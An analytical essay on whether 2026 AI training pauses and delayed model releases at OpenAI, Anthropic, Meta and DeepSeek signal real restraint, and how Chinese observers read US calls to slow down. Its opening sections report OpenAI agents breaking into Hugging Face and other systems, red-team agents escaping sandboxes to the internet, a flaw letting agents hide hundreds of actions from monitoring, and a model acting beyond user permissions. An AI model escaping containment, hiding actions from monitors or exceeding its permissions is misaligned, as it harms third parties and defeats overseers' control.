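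OpenAI had set a condition that it would restart only after checking that it had closed the gap and then doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. This is a firmer test than Anthropic's plan to begin its pretraining run when it is satisfied, but OpenAI ran the test and judged the result itself. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and concluded that agents had no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity".

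METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, announced on October 22 that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified this and had to rely on the company's account, although they had far more access than any rival.

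### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, during the wider pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things its users or developers had not permitted.

This explanation was awkward for OpenAI, which had promoted the previous version's alignment four weeks earlier. *Path to Astra* called GPT-6 Astra the company's most aligned model to date and described a test based on the Hugging Face attack, with very hard tasks and tempting off-limits targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. The explanation is fairly believable because a company looking for a flattering excuse would be unlikely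 to choose one that cast doubt on its newest selling point.

Shelving the model is weaker evidence of a sacrifice. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another public break-in would have hurt OpenAI. The company may have shelved the model for much the same reasons a manufacturer holds back a faulty product. It could also keep using the model internally, since it resumed internal inference on its frontier models on October 1.

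Outsiders could not be sure how many models OpenAI had given up. IANS reported that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved in the September 20 incident, although training had correctly penalized the model's behavior. That model may have been GPT-6.1 Astra, but IANS did not name it, and Reuters gave a different reason for shelving Astra.

### Releases and disclosure dates

Someone who followed only OpenAI's products would have seen a company moving quickly. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on September 3, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed at the end of the month. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Axios reported that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialized chips. Greg Brockman called Astra a "generational leap".

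OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but nobody outside the company can measure the delay. Axios reported on August 7 that the release timing was unclear. The model came out 27 days later, so OpenAI may have lost a month or hardly any time.

The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* later relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models despite public calls to slow down. The criticism is fair about releases, but OpenAI, like Google in the autumn, was releasing models it had already trained, and the training runs it paused in August would have affected later products.

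OpenAI's statements were the only way to learn when each pause began and ended, and some came late.

| Step | Began | Public learned of it | Ended | Public learned of the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week RL pause | Between mid-July and August 4 | August 18 | By August 18 | August 18 |
| Hold on the largest RL run | No date given | August 18 | August 28 | September 1 |
| Wider September pause | About September 25 | Within about two days | October 1 | October 23 |
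| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | September 28, from the press | No new release date | Not applicable |

OpenAI announced the September pause much faster than the first one, but took 22 days to announce that it had ended. A rival that paused its own training in response, and waited for OpenAI's announcement before restarting, would have been pausing alone for three weeks.

### Why an incident makes a pause easier to believe

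An incident like the July attack makes outsiders more likely to catch a developer that falsely claims to have paused, and it raises the penalty for being caught. If OpenAI had claimed to pause the affected work but continued it with the same security hole open, its agents might have broken into another company, whose records would show the date. Customers, courts and lawmakers would probably punish a second attack more severely than the first because it happened during an announced pause.

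Several outsiders also hold evidence about the incidents themselves. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. METR published its own investigation on August 26 and found that about 700 agents had taken part. According to Reuters, OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, and each can compare the warning with its own records. Outsiders made some discoveries without OpenAI's help. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the Associated Press reported it.

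Government investigators may learn more, because they can demand schedules and messages that would show when runs stopped. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, September 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating the leading laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Rivals may wait years to see any records these investigations obtain, if they ever do.

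But most of this evidence is about what the agents did in July, not which training runs were idle in August. METR's findings make it very likely that OpenAI had a reason to pause, and they make a pause in internet-connected work believable, since continuing would have been reckless. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI put its largest RL run on hold. If OpenAI had secretly started that run in a well-sealed cluster, the run would have had no victims and left no record on anyone else's computers. Rivals cared most about that run because it was to produce future versions of Astra.

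During the red-teaming in the September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on affected systems. After OpenAI reported the flaw, Brotli's developers released updated versions and published a record of it. A company can't easily fake a real vulnerability in other people's software, so this is good evidence that OpenAI did the security work it described, but it doesn't show that training stopped in the meantime.

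### Forced and chosen pauses

A pause is forced if the developer cannot continue or would clearly be worse off continuing than stopping, and chosen if it could have continued with little immediate harm to itself. After an incident, a pause is more likely to be forced, so it is harder to interpret as goodwill.

Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be cautious by nature or to stop only when it must. After a public break-in, almost any developer would pause, say 95% of the cautious ones and 80% of the others, so a pause raises the probability that this one is cautious from 50% to only 54%. Without an incident, perhaps 30% of cautious developers and 5% of the others would pause, and a pause would raise the probability to 86%. These numbers are illustrative, but a pause is weak evidence of caution whenever an incident would make both kinds of developer stop.

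A rival would therefore learn more from the steps OpenAI took beyond the minimum. OpenAI kept its largest RL run on hold for at least ten days after the two-week pause ended, and it applied strict controls to Astra even though Astra had not attacked anyone. In September it paused tool use across all its most capable models, when it could have repaired one gap and restarted one run. It also publicly disclosed an embarrassing incident that outsiders might never have discovered.

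Each of these steps has a less generous explanation. OpenAI may have held the large run only until engineers finished the new isolation controls. The restrictions on Astra followed from the Preparedness Framework, which required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote those rules itself and could have ignored them, so following them is some evidence of restraint. But it was already rewriting them in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and a rival could not know whether the next version would require a pause in the same circumstances.

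The September pause is the most ambiguous. OpenAI attributed it to the gap it had found in its own systems on September 20. The Associated Press connected it with the company's disclosure, a few hours earlier, that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites during the summer, and noted that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing laboratories to slow down. The pause may have been a broader response than the gap required, as OpenAI's account has it, an attempt to limit the damage from bad news, or both.

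The distinction helps predict how long a pause will last. A forced pause usually ends when the developer has fixed the problem, so a rival should expect it to be short. Both of OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks. OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Rivals could reasonably plan for more short interruptions but had little reason to count on a lasting slowdown.

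### How others explained the pauses

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, which suggests the government had not ordered the delay. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped the promise in February 2026.

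Forkast, a trade news site, also treated the August pause as a real operational decision. It argued that an internal risk threshold had triggered the pause, citing OpenAI's August 7 finding about Astra. That finding may explain the hold on the large run, but the two-week pause had probably begun earlier, and OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, a blog post by the marketing company SmarterX, called the announcement one of the clearest admissions yet that laboratories are straining to control their models, which would make the pause evidence more of trouble than of restraint.

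Altman presented the pause as a choice, writing on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". In the online discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, one commenter pointed out that the company seemed to have paused only some of its training, and only for two weeks.

Brockman later said OpenAI had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. This would have slowed products more than the training of new models. Like Anthropic's figures for reassigned staff, the claim comes only from the company.

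Investors' views are harder to find. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in September, so no share price could show their reaction. The day after the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). That suggests OpenAI did not expect the pauses to deter investors. But the valuation was only an asking price, and investors could accept it because of the company's growing revenue, whatever they thought of the pauses.

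About two weeks after OpenAI's August post, Anthropic disclosed its own pause of several weeks in higher-risk RL environments, and Axios reported that Anthropic repeated its call for the whole industry to pace itself. The two companies may therefore have been holding back RL training at the same time during the summer, before either had announced it. Altman has since argued that labs know too little about how their competitors develop AI.

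## Models held back or late at Anthropic and Meta

Developers rarely publish their target release dates, so outsiders can see when a model came out but not whether it was late. Anthropic says it held back its first Claude model in 2022 and Claude Mythos in 2026 for safety reasons. At Meta, insiders blamed poor results for the Behemoth model's delay, while chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company had delayed another product, Muse, out of caution.

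### The first Claude model

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from early 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said Anthropic was unsure how safe such a new technology was and whether it wanted to start a race. He thought waiting had "real commercial consequences", because Anthropic might otherwise have had the success that went to ChatGPT.

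The public appears to have learned of the delay on March 8, 2023, after it had ended. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) disclosed that the company had trained Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and had now begun deploying it because the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. By then, ChatGPT had been out for more than three months. Rivals could not have responded to Anthropic's restraint in 2022 because Anthropic had not told the public that the model existed.

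The length of the delay is also uncertain. Nine months or more passed between the spring of 2022 and March 2023, so Amodei's six-month figure must count from a later date, presumably when Claude would have been ready for customers. Neither account gives that date.

His two reasons would lead a rival to expect different behavior. A company that is unsure whether its model is safe will wait until its tests are reassuring, while one that is afraid of starting a race will have little reason to wait once somebody else starts one. Anthropic's 2023 explanation fits the second reason better. A rival that understood this could have predicted that Anthropic would release Claude soon after a competitor released something similar, whatever Anthropic's tests showed.

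ChatGPT's success may make Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot in the summer of 2022 look like a bigger sacrifice than the company thought it was making. Hardly anyone knew then how popular a chatbot would become, so Anthropic may have expected to give up much less. A rival judging the company's character needs to know what Anthropic expected to lose, and ChatGPT's later success doesn't show that.

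### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Outsiders knew much more about the delay in 2026. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos from February 24, according to the model's system card. Fortune (2026) reported that the public first heard of the model through a data leak in March. On April 7 Anthropic announced the model and explained the restrictions. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general release. The company's safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require that decision.

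According to the announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic would not release similar models until it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a less risky Opus model. Willison found the security risks credible and thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

In the meantime, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation as defensive partners, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organizations. In a post about expanding the project, Anthropic said it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

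On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a public version called Fable 5. If a user asks it about a high-risk subject such as cyberattacks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

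Customers could see that the safeguard existed, because they received answers from the older model. They could not tell whether the safeguard was strong enough, or whether Anthropic could have had it ready in April. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to end the wait, since it had filed to go public a week earlier.

### How much of its lead Anthropic gave up

Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei replied in October to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticized Anthropic's handling of its leaked draft bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. He said Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make one generally available until June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

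The delay was at most four months, because Anthropic would not have released Mythos on the day it first had a working version. It still had to test the model and write a system card. If it would otherwise have released the model on April 7, the delay was about two months.

The size of Anthropic's lead depends on what observers measure. A lead of several months in cyberattack abilities is plausible. US officials judged that by the summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos, and in October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. On that evidence, the wait used up a large part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

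Mythos's lead over other companies' models may have been smaller in general ability than in cyberattacks. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz discussed Mythos's score on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos was well above the trend of earlier Claude models. The technology writer Ramez Naam compared it with other companies' models and concluded that Claude had moved from clearly behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether that analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but considered the comparison with earlier Claude models more useful for predicting what comes next. If Naam is right, Amodei's "several-month" lead describes Mythos's skill at cyberattacks better than its general ability.

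### Was Anthropic short of chips?

Some observers thought that Anthropic could not serve Mythos to everyone. On the day of the announcement, Pouladian (2026), in *The Compute Confession*, argued on an investment blog that the company lacked the hardware to run the model widely and was presenting this limit as a safety decision. A month later Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that the accusation had grown louder, partly because Anthropic's services had become notoriously unreliable and partly because outside analysts doubted that Mythos was such a large advance. Anthropic maintained that its only motive was safety.

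Some evidence supports the shortage theory. Mythos is larger than the Opus models, and larger models generally need more compute for each answer. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent and $125 per million they received. It also rationed Fable 5 in June. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's Mythos goes public* reported that subscribers could use the model at no extra cost only until June 22 and would then need usage credits.

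But a chip shortage does not explain why Anthropic refused to sell Mythos to most customers at any price. A company with too few chips can raise its price until demand matches supply. Anthropic instead committed up to $100 million in free credits to its partners and others in the program, an odd use of scarce capacity unless it valued their defensive work. The credits may also win customers, so they do not prove a safety motive.

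In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz took Anthropic's word because it had publicly demonstrated many software flaws and because a false claim would quickly have backfired with so many large technology and security firms involved. These partners could judge whether Mythos found real vulnerabilities, but they had no particular insight into how many chips Anthropic had free.

Suppose Anthropic was sincerely worried but had enough chips to serve only a fifth of the customers who wanted Mythos. By withholding it from the public, Anthropic would have lost only a fifth of the sales that a company with enough chips for all of them would have lost, so a rival would learn less from the decision.

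### Behemoth and Muse

In April 2025 Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it called "one of the smartest LLMs in the world", according to RTÉ. In mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported that Behemoth was late. Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025) said that engineers were struggling to improve it significantly, and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a release.

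Meta's internal target for releasing Behemoth moved from April to June, and then to "fall or later". Nusca (2025) pointed out that Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so without the leak outsiders would not have known that it had missed two targets. investingLive (2025) added that executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team and might reorganize the AI product group.

Meta did not release Behemoth that autumn. Its next model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was its first since hiring Alexandr Wang to lead its AI work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Kahn described it as an early test of Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar AI push. Meta had responded to its disappointment by spending heavily to catch up, so a rival that mistook Behemoth's absence for restraint and slowed down would have made a serious error.

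On September 15, 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). That article calls Muse a model, but Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* calls it an AI agent. Meta also uses the Muse name for its models. If Mint is right, Meta held back a product built on its models and may not have delayed the models.

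Zuckerberg gave this explanation after Meta had launched Muse, and used it to argue that the industry did not need a collective slowdown. He did not give an original launch date. He also argued that people avoid agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies face heavy liability when their models cause harm. By that reasoning, Meta had good commercial reasons to wait, much as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so the delay is weak evidence of what Meta would sacrifice for safety.

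Zuckerberg also said in his post that Meta was using most of its computing power to serve people rather than to improve its own AI systems, a claim that has more to do with the pace of development. An inspector could have checked it against Meta's computing records if Zuckerberg had given a percentage and Meta had allowed access.

### Telling restraint from failure and shortage

An outsider who does not know why a model is late can compare the available evidence with what each cause would normally produce.

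| Evidence | Deliberate restraint | Technical failure | Shortage of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results at eventual release | Strong, unless the wait was long | Weak, or the model never appears | Strong |
| Access for selected partners | Likely, with partners who can reduce the danger | Unlikely | Likely, with partners who pay most |
| Rationing of existing products | No more than usual | No more than usual | Usage limits, outages or higher prices |
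| Departures of staff | Few | Departures or a reorganization of the model's team | Few |
| Timing of the explanation | At the start, with a condition for release | Late, or through a leak | Late, often after customers complain |
| Rivals' models | Need months to match it | Already match or beat it | Soon match it, if rivals have more chips |

Behemoth fits the failure column best. Meta never released it, the explanation came from a leak, and a reorganization followed. But staff departures are weak evidence, since researchers also leave successful teams when a competitor offers more money. The diagnosis of failure depends mostly on a few people who talked to the Wall Street Journal. If they had kept quiet, outsiders would have seen only a promising preview and then a long silence, and Meta could have said it was being careful.

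The evidence on Mythos falls in both columns of the table. The choice of partners, the stated condition for release and the months that rivals needed to match its cyber skills point to restraint. Fable 5 also performed strongly, and Anthropic said it led on nearly every benchmark the company tested. The unreliable service and the rationing in June point to a shortage. The table is a poor fit here because it treats restraint and shortage as alternatives. It is also not useful enough early on, because in April a rival could see the partners, the outages and Anthropic's explanation, but had to wait until summer for evidence about Fable 5's performance and competing models.

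If Anthropic's account is true, the table gives the wrong answer for the first Claude. The company said nothing about the delay until it was over, which the table lists as a sign of failure or shortage. By then competitors had narrowed the gap, so the benchmark results could not show how far ahead Claude had been. Benchmarks will likewise fail to show the lead of any developer that waits until others catch up.

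If Anthropic feared starting a race in 2022, it also had a reason not to announce that it had a powerful chatbot in reserve, since the announcement could have started one. But its silence left no public record of the restraint. In his post on the system card, Mowshowitz called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer did not at first release to the public at all. OpenAI had initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019. Mowshowitz did not count the first Claude, probably because Anthropic withheld it quietly.

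Most of the table is blank for Muse. Zuckerberg explained the delay only afterwards, which is slight evidence that a failure or shortage caused it, but a company that delays a product for routine safety work might do the same. None of the reports gives evidence of technical trouble. A rival should therefore believe much the same about Meta as it did before his post.

A developer's explanation for a delay is easier to fake than the other evidence, because the developer can write a convincing one in an afternoon, or in advance if it expects a model to fail. It is much harder to hide outages from paying customers or to make a weak model perform well in other people's tests. A developer that let partners try a disappointing model to make its delay look deliberate would be relying on dozens of organizations not to mention the results.

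### Why a late release says little about development

A rival that correctly identifies restraint learns only that the developer postponed selling the model. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos for 15 weeks before the public got Fable 5, while most competitors' researchers could not use an Anthropic model of this class to speed up their own work. A public release would have given both sides access.

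How much this helped Anthropic is uncertain. Employees informally estimated that Mythos made their research around four times as fast, while Greenblatt estimated a speed-up of about 1.55 times. The advantage over Opus 4.8, which competitors could also buy, was probably smaller than either figure. If it was 20%, Anthropic would have done in 15 weeks the research that would have taken 18 weeks with Opus 4.8. Faster progress on the next model would have offset part of what it lost commercially by waiting.

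Outsiders would notice that progress only later, if at all. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic said its human researchers had made the advances behind Mythos without significant help from AI. It admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive, and it gave external reviewers more information. Mowshowitz pointed out that the test shows only how people built Mythos. Any effect of using Mythos to build something else would take another few months to appear, and much of that time fell within the wait.

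A model that is never released can still contribute to others. Meta described Behemoth as a teacher for its Llama models, meaning that smaller models learn from its outputs. In 2022 Anthropic used the first Claude for safety research, and its *Core views on AI safety* acknowledges that techniques for making models more helpful and reliable are often economically valuable too.

Release dates also give a misleading idea of speed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It released Mythos publicly about four months later, but had announced it after two months and first used it internally after less than one. Development of the two models also overlapped, so none of these intervals shows how long Mythos took to build. If Anthropic had held Mythos back for another six months, its progress would have looked slower to outsiders even though development had not slowed.

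Anthropic kept releasing Opus models while it withheld Mythos, so without the leak and the announcement, an observer might not have noticed a gap. Releases prove only the minimum capability a developer had by a given date, so a gap in them doesn't rule out more capable internal models. Someone has to examine the models inside the company to find out how capable they are, as METR began to do at Anthropic in August.

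## How the United States and China read each other's delays

When models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek were delayed in 2025 and 2026, American analysts blamed trouble with chips. When the heads of American laboratories called for a slower pace in September 2026, Chinese officials and commentators mostly saw an attempt to hold China back. Both explanations stem from US export controls, which stop Chinese companies from buying the most powerful American chips.

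### DeepSeek's late models

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund with a stock of powerful Nvidia chips, released R1 in January 2025. The low-cost chatbot performed about as well as its American rivals and sent US technology shares tumbling. DeepSeek's next model, R2, was due in May but did not appear. In August the Financial Times reported the cause, citing three people familiar with the matter. According to Investing.com's summary, *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025), DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

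The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that Chinese regulators had encouraged the switch to Huawei, and that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. Both articles rely on the same three unnamed people, but outside experts found the story plausible. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said Huawei's software had a reputation for being worse than Nvidia's (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

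DeepSeek's next flagship model, V4, was late too. On January 9, 2026, the technology news site The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that V4 would come out within weeks. Preview versions appeared in late April, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). As with Meta's Behemoth, outsiders could measure the delay only against leaked release plans.

In Daily Sabah's *Industry awaits DeepSeek's new model seen as test of China's AI*, an AFP report from April, the fund manager Stephen Wu said V4's delay pointed to "friction" in building advanced models without free access to Nvidia's best chips. Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint said moving to Chinese chips would need substantial re-engineering, which can slow development. DeepSeek did not comment.

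Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports a more flattering explanation from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, CCTV. The account presented the delay as a strategic move toward Chinese hardware, which would mean DeepSeek chose to wait for the sake of self-reliance rather than safety.

The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* reported that a senior Trump administration official told Reuters DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US export controls forbid, in a data center in mainland China. The official said DeepSeek might remove the technical traces and publicly credit Huawei. The alleged concealment concerns DeepSeek's hardware, not its pace of development, and the claim comes from one unnamed official whose government enforces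 the controls. Nvidia called a related claim, that smugglers had taken Blackwell chips apart abroad and shipped them to China, "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence for it.

None of these explanations involves deliberate restraint. The omission was reasonable, because DeepSeek had not claimed to be holding anything back and there was other evidence of a shortage. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were still struggling with the more complex work of training. *DeepSeek reportedly pauses second funding round amid market and geopolitical scrutiny* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that transcripts attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, leaked in July and set off an online debate about China's dependence on American hardware. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big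 on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, citing two people, reported that Liang had told investors he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

Liang's forecast was more useful to an American rival than any of the explanations, because it gave a rough date by which to expect DeepSeek to speed up.

### How China read the American call to slow down

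Amodei's first essay on pacing, dated September 12, proposed both restraint and containment. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to crack down on chip smuggling. He also wanted to stop unauthorized distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) pointed out in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (roughly, "Whether or not AI brakes, China always gets dragged in", 2026) that Amodei wanted any slowdown, at least in the near term, to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies.

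Chinese officials responded to the idea of containing China's AI development. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, says he was answering a Reuters reporter's question about the calls by Elon Musk and others for a slowdown, and about the idea that Chinese strength in AI might threaten national security. Guo did not address whether the Americans really meant to slow down.

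*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan remarks that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. President Trump had rejected a slowdown on September 13, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A Chinese official who thinks Anthropic speaks for Washington will therefore see the US government contradicting itself, when the disagreement is between Anthropic and the president.

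The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, made the same argument at greater length and called the essay a "Cold War playbook". HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本* summarizes its commentary, which accused Amodei of wanting to cut off China's access to technology, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown. The commentary argued that pacing AI development without China would be pointless because China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI.

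Stan also quotes three researchers the newspaper interviewed. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions that would slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as decisive for national security.

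Xiao's point is partly commercial, and other writers took it further. In *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), published on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅), Li Yuhua attributed a business motive to each American supporter of a slowdown. Li argued that Anthropic wanted to turn its safety expertise into an industry standard that it could referee, OpenAI needed relief from enormous capital spending, and Musk wanted time for his own company to catch up. The title compares the proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. In Li's view, China would have to join a slowdown on American terms or take the blame for refusing.

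Guancha supported the commercial reading by quoting David Sacks, the former White House official who had accused Anthropic of fearmongering in 2025. Sacks said that companies worried about their models were free to slow down on their own, and that giving up some performance for reliability was simply good business.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, was less dismissive of Amodei's motives. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), he wrote that he believed Amodei wanted to slow the frontier to reduce the risks of AI. He also thought that American laboratories were in trouble because their computing power had grown faster than their ability to control AI agents, and that this had forced Amodei to speak out. But Hu argued that Amodei also wanted the slowdown to be a "cage" (牢笼) for Chinese AI.

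Hu's essay shows the limits of sorting these reactions by motive. He accepts that the caution is sincere and sees signs of trouble, but still concludes that China must not let its guard down. A Chinese reader who agrees with him would not change course even if an inspector proved that Anthropic was worried about safety. Beijing's rejection of Amodei's essay does not mean that it dismisses the risks, since the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on preventing and managing AI security risks.

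The official statements are also better evidence of what Beijing wanted to say in public than of what it believes. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet on September 24 and were expected to discuss AI, so neither government had reason to praise the other's restraint ten days earlier.

All these reactions were to a proposal. There is little record of how China read the actual pauses, and statements from the heads of its leading laboratories are hard to find. The business newspaper Yicai reported Anthropic's November delay without questioning its motive. Fan (2026), in *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, mentioned only that the decision came as the Democrats regained control of Congress. 凤凰网's *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), from the news site Phoenix, was more skeptical, but its criticism came from Americans. It quoted Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thought that neither Anthropic's 14-day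 wait nor the proposed 60 to 90 days would contain the risk. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered important in its finding that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

### How export controls blur the signal

A country short of chips cannot easily show that it is slow by choice. If DeepSeek postponed a training run for safety reasons in 2027 and said so, American analysts would probably still blame a chip shortage, which has been a good explanation for late Chinese models in the past. A company that lacked chips could also make the same announcement. DeepSeek would need to show that it had the chips and left them idle or used them for something else.

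That proof could be awkward to provide. If the official who spoke to Reuters was right, some of DeepSeek's best chips are there in breach of American law. DeepSeek could not prove its restraint without revealing them, because an inspector who confirmed that a run was ready to start would also confirm the breach. The CCTV account also suggests that Chinese state media prefer to present a delay as progress toward self-reliance. Admitting that a company had the necessary chips and chose not to use them would fit that story badly.

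The more effective US chip export controls are, the less a Chinese delay reveals about intentions, because a chip shortage could also explain it. If Chinese laboratories had plenty of chips, the US government could more easily tell whether China was holding back, but it would also face a stronger competitor.

Chip controls also make American restraint harder for China to believe. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expressed the Chinese objection by asking, if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while limiting its access to chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A developer that fears losing control of AI would support both a slowdown and chip controls, because it would not want a less careful rival to take the lead. But a developer that only wanted to stay ahead of China might support both too, so Chinese observers can learn little about a developer's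 motives from its support for both.

Amodei's condition that the democracies must keep their lead makes an American slowdown a weaker signal to China. A costly signal requires the sender to give something up in the relationship it is meant to change. Anthropic may have given up a lot against OpenAI and Google by delaying its pretraining run, but a slowdown designed never to endanger the American lead gives up little against China. Amodei sets this condition, and insists on strict verification of any agreement, because he fears that the United States might limit itself while China does not, and that China might then gain geopolitical dominance. But Chinese readers see only that the Americans will stop slowing down when China gets close.

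Anthropic postponed its pretraining run partly to protect its model weights from theft. In September, Hu listed protecting weights from hackers among the measures he considered hostile, alongside the chip ban. The same step reassures Anthropic's investors, but a reader like Hu would see it as another barrier to China.

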